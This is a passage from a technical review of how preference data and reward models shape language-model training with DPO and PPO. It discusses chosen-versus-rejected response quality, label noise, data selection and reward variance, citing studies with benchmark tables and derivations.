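| Flan V2 prompts | 20,939 | 62.4 | 48.9 | 58.9 |
| UltraChat prompts | 9,929 | 59.9 | 48.1 | 58.6 |
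| Evol-Instruct prompts | 10,000 | 58.4 | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT prompts | 19,948 | 60.2 | 50.3 | 57.9 |
| FalseQA prompts | 2,339 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| TruthfulQA prompts | 811 | 55.7 | 45.4 | 56.7 |

The strength of the models that generated the responses hardly mattered. The three groups scored within 0.8 points of one another, and the group with the strongest models scored lowest. Ivison and colleagues infer that GPT-4's judgments about which response is better matter more than the quality of the responses.

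The results don't fully support that inference. The paper's most direct evidence for the labels is the comparison between the two versions of UltraFeedback, where averaging GPT-4's ratings of separate aspects beat its single overall rating by 0.7 points. A difference of 0.7 or 0.8 between single runs could easily be noise. Also, the models' average ratings span about 0.4 points in the strong group and about 1 point in the weak group, so the contrast within pairs probably shrank as the chosen responses improved. The effects of better responses and lower contrast may have cancelled out.

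The choice of prompts made a somewhat larger difference, though the prompt sources also differed in how much data they supplied. Five of the six sources scored best in at least one category. ShareGPT prompts gave the best instruction following but the worst safety, and Flan V2 prompts gave the best truthfulness. Oddly, training on 811 pairs built from TruthfulQA's own questions slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score. Every part of the dataset scored more than two points below the whole, which is consistent with a benefit from variety, amount or both.

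### Where each property enters the gradient

The gradient of the DPO loss gives a reason for each of the five properties to matter. Write $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, $v_c$ for the gradient of the log-probability that the policy gives the chosen response, and $v_r$ for the same gradient for the rejected response. Each training step moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,(v_c-v_r)\Big]$$

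The difference of gradients on the right pushes the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor in front of it weights the pair by the probability still given to the wrong order.

A wrong label reverses the gradient update and can also make it larger. Suppose the policy already favours the better response by an implicit-reward margin of 2. The pair has a weight of 0.12 if it is labelled correctly and 0.88 if the labels are swapped, so the wrong label makes the update about seven times as large.

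The quality of the chosen response matters through the first gradient, the same one SFT uses, because a better response is a better text to imitate. Contrast matters because the second gradient is subtracted from the first. Whatever the two responses share tends to cancel, and the policy learns from the remaining differences. If almost everything cancels, those differences may be mostly accidental variations in wording. If the rejected response is absurdly bad, the policy soon separates the pair, and the pair's weight shrinks toward zero.

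The prompts determine the situations in which training pushes the model toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. With more pairs, accidental differences between chosen and rejected responses average out better, while the effect of a difference that recurs in every pair adds up.

### The case for the chosen response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the chosen responses largely determine how well DPO works. Their theory starts from the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_r$, that policy is

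$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

A response gains probability when it appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. This suggests why the rejected responses might matter less than the chosen ones. Two sets of rejected responses can look very different, but if they differ only in kinds of response that are almost never chosen, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency stays about the same wherever the policy puts most of its probability.

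Pan and colleagues also show that DPO does not directly raise the probability of an excellent response that is missing from the data. In their theorem, training leaves the probability of such a response unchanged. This is an idealization, because a real network uses the same parameters for every response, so training on one pair changes the probabilities of many other responses.

The rejected responses have almost no effect on DPO training if the chosen responses stay fixed, the current policy generates every rejected one, and $\beta$ is small. The gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, because the probabilities must sum to one. A small $\beta$ keeps DPO's weight on each pair near one half, so the rejected term averages out to almost nothing, leaving SFT on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. Pan and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback prompts,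 starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1. This form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen responses and 12.7 for the starting model.

For the main experiment, they collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a large reward model. They then built pairs from responses at different ranks and averaged each result over three runs.

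| Chosen / rejected (UltraFeedback prompts) | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / second best | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| Second best / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Second worst / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Compared with the best/worst pairs, replacing the rejected response with a much better one lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by 2.9 points. Replacing the chosen response with a much worse one lowers it by 10.7. On GSM8K, the two changes lower the score by 1.4 and 1.1 points, so the chosen response doesn't matter more than the rejected one there.

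Lowering the quality of the chosen response also narrows the gap between it and the rejected one, so the table doesn't fully separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues therefore built further datasets that hold either the quality or the gap roughly constant. With similar gaps, better chosen responses raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 7.1 and 8.7 points. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap raised them by 0.8 and 1.4. The changes in quality and gap differed in size, but the conclusion holds after adjusting for that. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by 2.3 to 4.0 points for each point of reward-model score added to the chosen response, and by 0.3 to 0.9 for each point that only widened the gap. Keeping the gap constant meant improving the rejected responses too, so the larger gains strictly reflect better pairs, not only better chosen responses.

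### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, report gains that imitation of the chosen response can't explain. In their simplest experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. The model already wrote more headings than either, 5.9 on average. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. With the labels reversed, DPO lowered the average to 1.1, and with three headings in both responses, it barely changed the average.

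The pattern is similar for general quality, but the effect is much smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as strong as that small Llama or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

In their largest experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. The original data came from strong models, including some with more than 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o rated the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. The resulting model averaged 63.4 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 63.0 for the original data and 57.2 before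 preference training.

Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5, about the same as the model in training, but it scores higher on seven of the eleven benchmarks, including MATH (63.1 against 31.2). Those seven benchmarks accounted for about 85% of the total gain. Still, the trained model ended well above Qwen on some of them, scoring 83.4 against 77.7 on GSM8K and 36.1 against 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When the researchers used smaller models for both the chosen and rejected responses, the trained model's average still rose by 2.1 points, even though the model that wrote the chosen responses averages only 45.8.

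Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of that angle for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the two teachers that supply the chosen and rejected answers. Training can improve the student if

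$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\, s \;>\; 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The first term is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, however bad both are. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so $s$ is usually close to zero. The teachers' errors still build up if training goes on too long. Language models learn from overlapping text, so their errors may well be more alike than the proof needs them to be.

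The researchers then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Gains grew with the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Which model wrote the chosen responses mattered mainly when it was much weaker than the model in training. Training made the model worse when the 72B model's responses were chosen over those of the 32B or 14B model. In both cases, the chosen responses became less probable along with the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does most harm when both responses are better than anything the model in training would write, since it then learns to avoid good answers.

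### Do the two findings conflict?

Pan et al. and Geng et al. used the same SFT model, so the starting point can't explain the difference between their results. They largely agree that the two responses in a preference pair need some contrast, and that increasing it beyond a sufficient level adds little.

The two studies' chosen responses differ in how useful they are as training examples, so it is unsurprising that the chosen response looks decisive in one and the difference between responses in the other. In Pan and colleagues' data, SFT on the best responses already delivers most of the AlpacaEval 2 gain, so the gradient that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses can produce nearly all of it. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the responses are weaker and SFT on them makes the model worse, so only the difference between the chosen and rejected responses can help.

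Differences in benchmarks widen the disagreement. Pan and colleagues mostly report AlpacaEval 2, and they used a reward model to pick the best of five responses. The reward model and the benchmark's GPT-4 judge may well give high scores to the same kinds of responses. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses soon stops helping, but they measured this with an average over eleven benchmarks.

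The two do conflict on one point. Pan and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to expect a DPO-trained model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Yet training on Qwen pairs from a model that scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2 produced a score of 36.1, close to the 36.5 that Pan and colleagues reached with their best/worst pairs.

Their own formula allows the policy to produce a higher share of good responses than the chosen data contains. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are good, the rejected responses come from the reference model, and 60% of the chosen responses are good. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes good responses 60% of the time, matching the chosen data. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so 98% of the time. DPO raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the power $1/\beta$, so at commonly used values of $\beta$, a small but consistent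 difference between chosen and rejected responses can make the policy much better than the chosen examples.

Consistency may also help to explain why Geng and colleagues' cheap pairs worked so well. Each pair contrasts the same two models, so whatever distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one recurs throughout the dataset. Such contrasts aren't always useful, however. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes pairs from the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ZeroSearch, a search model, that failed to improve a stronger model.

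### How accurate do the labels need to be?

Many labels can be wrong without reversing the preference a policy learns, provided the errors are random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the DPO loss for a pair is lowest when the implicit-reward margin equals the log-odds of the label in the dataset. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, the best margin is $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. If a random fifth of the labels are then flipped, that response is marked as chosen 74% of the time, and the best margin falls to about 1.05. The policy still learns to prefer the same response, but less strongly. The preference reverses only when more than half of the labels are flipped.

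Reward models, which learn from the same kind of loss, tolerate a lot of noise too. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with half of its labels replaced by random ones still scored 75.7% on RewardBench. With only random labels, it scored 53.2%, little better than guessing. Noise reduced accuracy least on safety and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its predicted scaling trend still held when noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, although in theory the trend takes more comparisons to appear with noisy labels. A larger dataset can therefore partly offset random label errors.

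Geng and colleagues tested how much label accuracy matters for a whole training run. The original labels for the Qwen pairs always counted the larger model's response as better. When GPT-4o relabeled the pairs, it agreed with 80.5% of those labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels, so changing about a fifth of the labels made no clear difference.

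Individual labels of this kind can be much less accurate on reasoning problems. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* checked them against known answers and found that, in reasoning pairs with exactly one correct response, the larger model had written it only about two thirds of the time. Fewer than a quarter of all pairs had exactly one correct response. In most of the others, both were wrong.

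The correctness of the final answers in preference data may be a poor guide to what the policy learns. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of maths pairs built from the same 3,500 problems, one set for each combination of right or wrong chosen and rejected answers. All four sets raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. The usual combination of a right answer chosen over a wrong one did best, but even preferring wrong solutions to right ones produced a gain.

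Lee, Zhou and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. That is plausible, but none of their four sets is a control with random labels, so some of the gain might come simply from training on maths solutions, regardless of which one the label favours. When Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in a comparable experiment with general prompts, the gain disappeared and the model got slightly worse.

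This tolerance does not extend to systematic errors. If annotators consistently reward toxicity or length, a model trained on their labels learns to favor it, and collecting more such data strengthens the effect. The Chatbot Arena results look like an example of this.

### Pairs that barely differ

Developers often throw out pairs whose two responses have similar scores, because they expect the label to be nearly random. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs have ratings less than one point apart. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three score-margin ranges, and AlpacaEval 2 scores fell as the margins narrowed. They didn't hold the quality of the chosen response fixed. Pairs with a wide margin usually have a better chosen response, so part of this trend may be the effect that Pan and colleagues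 measured.

Pang and colleagues then used the narrow-margin pairs for SFT instead of DPO. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the other pairs, from widest margin to narrowest, then runs SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 narrowest pairs. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. The win rate was also higher than when they discarded the narrowest pairs and skipped the final SFT stage.

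The DPO gradient subtracts the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability from that of the chosen response. When the two responses are nearly the same, this subtraction cancels most of the useful signal and leaves accidental differences. SFT trains only on the chosen response, so it keeps that signal. A pair can therefore contain a good response and still be a bad pair for DPO.

However, MixDPO's benefit depends on the benchmark and the cut-off. On Arena-Hard, another test with a model as judge, its win rate was 16.6%, below ordinary DPO's 20.4%. When Pang and colleagues moved half of the dataset to the SFT stage, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 3.8%, almost its starting level.

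### Better prompts and more pairs

A vague or incomplete prompt limits how good any response to it can be. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality, had Llama 3 8B write several responses to each, and scored them with a reward model. Both the best and the worst responses scored higher when the prompt was good. Better prompts can therefore improve the chosen response and make the rejected one less obviously bad, which keeps the pair's weight in the gradient from vanishing too early in training.

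They then repaired weak prompts before building the pairs. If either of two trial responses scored below a threshold, GPT-4o criticized the prompt and rewrote it, up to three times. DPO on pairs from 32,000 original prompts gave Llama 3 8B a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 11.9%, and the repaired prompts raised this to 18.8%. Mistral 7B gained less, from 13.0% to 14.6%, and its MT-Bench score slipped slightly. (MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions that a model grades from 1 to 10.)

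Human raters found that 88% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task, so some rewrites changed it. The repair also introduces GPT-4o's criteria for a good prompt. But ordinary paraphrasing scored 9.8%, lower than leaving the prompts unchanged, so rewording alone doesn't explain the gain.

Extra pairs seem to add less when they come from the same prompts. In a very small experiment on writing sonnets, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that 65 pairs from 65 prompts gave a slight improvement over SFT, but 325 pairs from the same prompts gave no improvement. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found diminishing returns from larger DPO datasets on a narrow task, teaching Llama 3.1 8B when to resist persuasion and when to accept a correction.

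A small, well-chosen subset can sometimes replace a larger dataset. Lee, Zhou and colleagues selected the 5,000 maths pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality, as rated by another model. On hard maths problems, a model trained on these pairs scored within 0.65 points of the 60% achieved with all 16,500. They don't report results for a random 5,000 pairs, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

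### Does careful selection beat a random sample?

Selection looks less effective in studies that compare it with simpler alternatives. When Lee, Lee and Chang filtered the original data by reward instead of repairing its prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 11.9% on the full data to 9.0%. Filtering the repaired data caused a larger relative drop, from 18.8% to 10.1%. Discarding a weak pair also discards its prompt, and that loss can outweigh the gain in average quality.

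*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for filtering. Mistral 7B wrote 54,236 responses, and three copies of Qwen3 8B rated them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and subtracted a small penalty. The filter kept a response only if the raters agreed that it was clearly good or clearly bad, which left 1,871. The researchers then trained a model on these with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single responses marked as good or bad. The model scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.10 when trained on a random sample of the same size and 7.05 when trained on the unfiltered set.

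The ablations make the result look less secure. Mistral scored 7.41 before any of this training, and nearly every simpler filter left it worse off:

| Training data | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral 7B) | | 7.41 |
| No filter | 54,236 | 7.05 |
| Random sample | 1,871 | 7.10 |
| Helpfulness rater only | 1,871 | 7.18 |
| Score thresholds, agreement not required | 4,297 | 7.24 |
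| Full filter without the flaw-finding step | 2,043 | 7.24 |
| Full filter | 1,871 | 7.50 |

The flaw-finding step shrank the dataset by only 172 examples but raised the score by 0.26, enough to turn a loss into a slight improvement over the original model. Yet when Yao and colleagues changed the rating model or its instructions, 15% to 29% of the selected examples were replaced and the score moved by no more than 0.05. It is hard to see why 172 examples should matter so much if hundreds of others are interchangeable. Other judges preferred the filtered model's answers by a wide margin to those of models trained with other methods on ordinary UltraFeedback data. With Llama 3.1 8B, however, training on the fully filtered data lowered the score from 7.85 to 7.80.

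*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for choosing which pairs to label in online DPO, where labelling costs money throughout training. The method first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, it had no consistent advantage in win rate over choosing pairs at random, and each round took about 20 times as long.

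The gradient suggests one reason. A large difference in implicit reward means that the policy already strongly prefers one response in the pair. If the judge picks the same response, the pair gets a small weight and changes the policy little, so the method helps only when the judge picks the other one. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that responses from the current policy are already so relevant that a random sample of them is good enough. All of the candidates also come from one model, so they vary less in quality than the datasets a developer could choose between.

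Active selection did help with Gemma 2B, the model most prone to collapse. On the harmlessness task with one of the judges, random selection cut the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with very large variation between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. The benefit was much smaller for the other models. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a method that selected for variety instead of uncertainty might still do better.

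## Why do better reward models improve the trained policy so little?

Ivison and colleagues found that the policy barely changed when they considerably improved the reward model, as judged by two direct measures. This is surprising because under PPO the policy learns from the preference data only through the reward model's scores, so a better reward model should produce a better policy.

### Four reward models, four similar policies

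They built four reward models from Tülu 2, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one model trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mix of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs, including all of UltraFeedback.

The researchers tested each reward model directly on RewardBench and with best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. For best-of-16, all four reward models chose from the same responses, so only their scores could make the results differ. The researchers then used PPO to train the 13B policy against each reward model on UltraFeedback prompts.

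| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

Without any selection, the SFT model averages about 51 on the best-of-16 benchmarks. With UltraFeedback as the training data, increasing the reward model's size from 13B to 70B raised the best-of-16 gain from 5.8 points to 10.3 (or about 10, based on the individual benchmark scores). It raised the PPO average by only 0.6 points, about 0.4 of which came from an increase on GSM8K from 53 to 58.

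The mixed data helped even less. At 13B, they raised the RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the PPO average fell to 61.6.

The four PPO averages lie within 1.2 points of one another, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 1 point between two single runs. These runs therefore show that the differences are small, but they can't reliably establish which reward model is best for PPO. The result was similar when the experiment was repeated with Llama 3 8B as the policy, where replacing an 8B reward model with the 70B one raised the average from 64.9 to 65.8.

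### Where the gain disappears

The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the best-of-16 average leaves out factuality and truthfulness and counts one attempt at each programming problem instead of ten. But leaving those two categories out of the PPO average too only widens the 70B model's lead from 0.6 to about 0.8 points. The separate scores are more informative than the averages.

| Benchmark | Best-of-16, 13B → 70B | PPO, 13B → 70B |
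|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.5 → 67.0 | 53.0 → 58.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.0 → 59.9 | about 51 → 50 |
| Coding | 34.6 → 39.3 | 47.7 → 47.3 |
| Instruction following | 53.1 → 55.3 | 54.4 → 55.8 |

(The PPO scores for BIG-Bench Hard follow from the published reasoning averages.)

On GSM8K, the larger reward model's advantage was 6.5 points in selection and 5.0 in training, so most of it carried over. On BIG-Bench Hard, an advantage of almost 10 points in selection disappeared entirely in training. BIG-Bench Hard and coding together account for more than half of the best-of-16 improvement.

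For coding, the ten attempts allowed after PPO may hide some of the gain. A policy that learns to favour the better of the solutions it could already write will improve a lot on its first attempt, but much less on the best of ten. This explanation doesn't apply to BIG-Bench Hard, where the model gets one attempt in both tests.

Best-of-16 also has an advantage over PPO because the reward model scores answers to the test questions themselves. In PPO, it only scores answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and the policy has to apply what it learned from them to the test questions. With the same reward model, best-of-16 raised the GSM8K score from the SFT model's 46.0 to 60.5, while PPO raised it to 53.0, about half the gain.

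About 40% of the 18.8-point RewardBench improvement from mixed data came from the safety category, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 85.9%. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model was close to chance on safety, yet the policy trained against it kept the SFT model's safety score of 91.8. Because this weakness hadn't hurt the policy, correcting it was unlikely to help much.

A reward model can even be worse than others at best-of-n selection and still train a better policy. On AlpacaEval 2, the 70B reward model trained on mixed data was the worst of the four at best-of-16 but produced the best policy under PPO.

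### Selection needs the right order, training needs a spread of scores

Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. If a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, the best of the N samples gets the highest score, however close the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-N.

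The accuracy of real reward models predicts best-of-N results well, even though these models are far from perfect. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on seven benchmarks, having each model choose from 16 responses by the same SFT model. The reward models' average scores on these benchmarks had a correlation of 0.87 with their accuracy on RewardBench 2. *RM-Bench* (2024), another accuracy test, reports the same pattern on code and maths for responses from Tülu 2 13B.

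PPO belongs to a family called policy gradient methods, which also use the size of the differences between scores. Razin and colleagues describe those differences with the reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each difference, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

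Suppose a policy can give just two responses to a prompt. It writes the better one with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the parameter that training adjusts, and the reward model scores that response higher by $\Delta$. The reward variance is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, and the slope of the expected reward as $\theta$ changes is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 1$, the slope is 0.25. With $\Delta = 0.01$, it is 0.0025, so the objective is a hundred times flatter, although the reward model is perfectly accurate in both cases. The slope is also tiny if $\Delta = 1$ but the policy produces the better response only once in a thousand attempts. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

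The same reasoning works for a full language model. Let $\bar r$ be the policy's average score on the prompt. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\|^2}$$

The inequality on the right is Cauchy-Schwarz. If every likely response gets nearly the same score, $r-\bar r$ is close to zero and so is the gradient. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start, because its gradient is zero while the policy and the reference model are identical.

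A small gradient at the start doesn't guarantee slow training, since the slope might steepen after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with the gradient. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

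If the average variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the minimum time rises tenfold. The bound holds for both the reward model's scores and the ground truth reward, the theory's term for the true quality of the responses. In a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, the exponent is −1/2, so a hundredfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold.

The bound implies that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast or useful. The theory also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and its constants depend on response length and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters.

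For the simplified policy, Razin and colleagues also show that whatever the starting point, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but raises true quality quickly. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to one excellent response and jumbles the others, so it depends on the policy sometimes writing that response. They then construct two reward models and two groups of policies where each reward model is fast for a different group and arbitrarily slow for the other, so no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

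Razin and colleagues doubt that multiplying every score by ten would help, even though it increases the variance a hundredfold, and rescaling did not change the results in their preliminary experiments. Developers estimate the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses. When the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise can dominate the estimate, and larger scores amplify the noise as much as the signal.

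### A perfectly accurate reward model that trained slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed to know the true quality of every response, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth and relabelled UltraFeedback's pairs with it. They trained reward models on 80% of the pairs and trained the policy on the prompts from the rest. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, after SFT.

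Five of the reward models differed only in where their training pairs came from. The starting policy wrote both responses for a share of the prompts, ranging from none to all, and the remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses. The researchers made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale to make the variances comparable.

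| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed ground truth | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

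They then trained the policy three times against each reward model with RLOO, a policy gradient method that saves compute by comparing each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a value model. The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model even beat training directly on the ground truth, which had a lower variance than any of the five reward models.

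The next table shows how well each property predicted the gains after one pass.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in its own reward | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

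Accuracy still mattered. With longer training, policies trained on the imperfect reward models stopped gaining true reward sooner than those trained on the ground truth, and could start to lose it. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the reference model.

These correlations rest on only six reward models, and the squeezed one strongly affects them. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own responses ranks the models in the same order as reward variance, so those five can't show which of the two properties matters. The negative correlation for that kind of accuracy comes from the squeezed model, which nobody would build in practice. The experiment shows that low variance can make an accurate reward model much less effective, but it is weaker evidence that variance explains why some ordinary reward models work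 better than others.

A further experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model raised true reward the most depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it also produced the largest gains in its own reward, but true reward didn't rise as much.

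### Could low variance explain the PPO results?

The theory may explain what Ivison and colleagues found. The 70B reward model may rank the policy's responses better than the 13B one without spreading their scores more widely. Best-of-16 uses only the ranking, so it would improve a lot, while PPO, which also depends on the spread, would improve slowly. Most of their PPO runs made a single pass over the prompts, so slow progress would produce a small gain.

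But Ivison and colleagues did not measure reward variance, so this remains a guess. There is also some reason to doubt it, because before every update they rescaled the gaps between the outcomes and the value model's estimates to a standard spread. This compensates for a reward model whose scores are uniformly close together. They also reported that PPO worked well with reward models whose scores had very different ranges. Low variance could still do harm if the differences between responses to one prompt were small compared with the value model's errors, because rescaling would amplify the errors too.

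In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, weakening the KL penalty helped only with the 70B reward model, which fits this explanation but does not confirm it. They take this as a sign that a larger reward model has fewer errors for the policy to exploit, but a difference in the scale of the rewards could also produce the result. The optimal policy depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$, and they did not put their reward models on a common scale. If the 70B model's scores were closer together, the same $\beta$ would restrict the policy more, and a weaker penalty would help even if the model had no fewer errors.

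A first estimate would take fairly little extra work. Each reward model had already scored 16 responses to every benchmark question for best-of-16, and the variance of those scores would provide the estimate.

### Accuracy on whose responses?

RewardBench measures accuracy on responses that other models wrote, but during PPO the reward model scores only what the policy writes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that researchers usually measure accuracy on a fixed preference dataset, and questions whether anyone has shown that this accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance. Razin and colleagues cite that paper and *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) for the observation that more accurate reward models don't always produce stronger policies.

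Of the five ordinary reward models in Razin and colleagues' table, the one that was most accurate on UltraFeedback's responses was least accurate on the policy's. Something similar could well have happened to the 13B reward model with mixed data, which gained 18.8 points on RewardBench but only 1.4 at best-of-16.

This explanation can't explain the result for the 70B UltraFeedback model, though. In best-of-16, that model selected from responses by the same policy that PPO would start from, and it selected much better ones than the 13B model did. Its advantage therefore held on the policy's own responses, at least before training changed the policy.

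### Does the policy exploit the reward model's errors?

The KL penalty is meant to limit over-optimization, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good. Ivison and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) for the finding that larger reward models are less prone to it.

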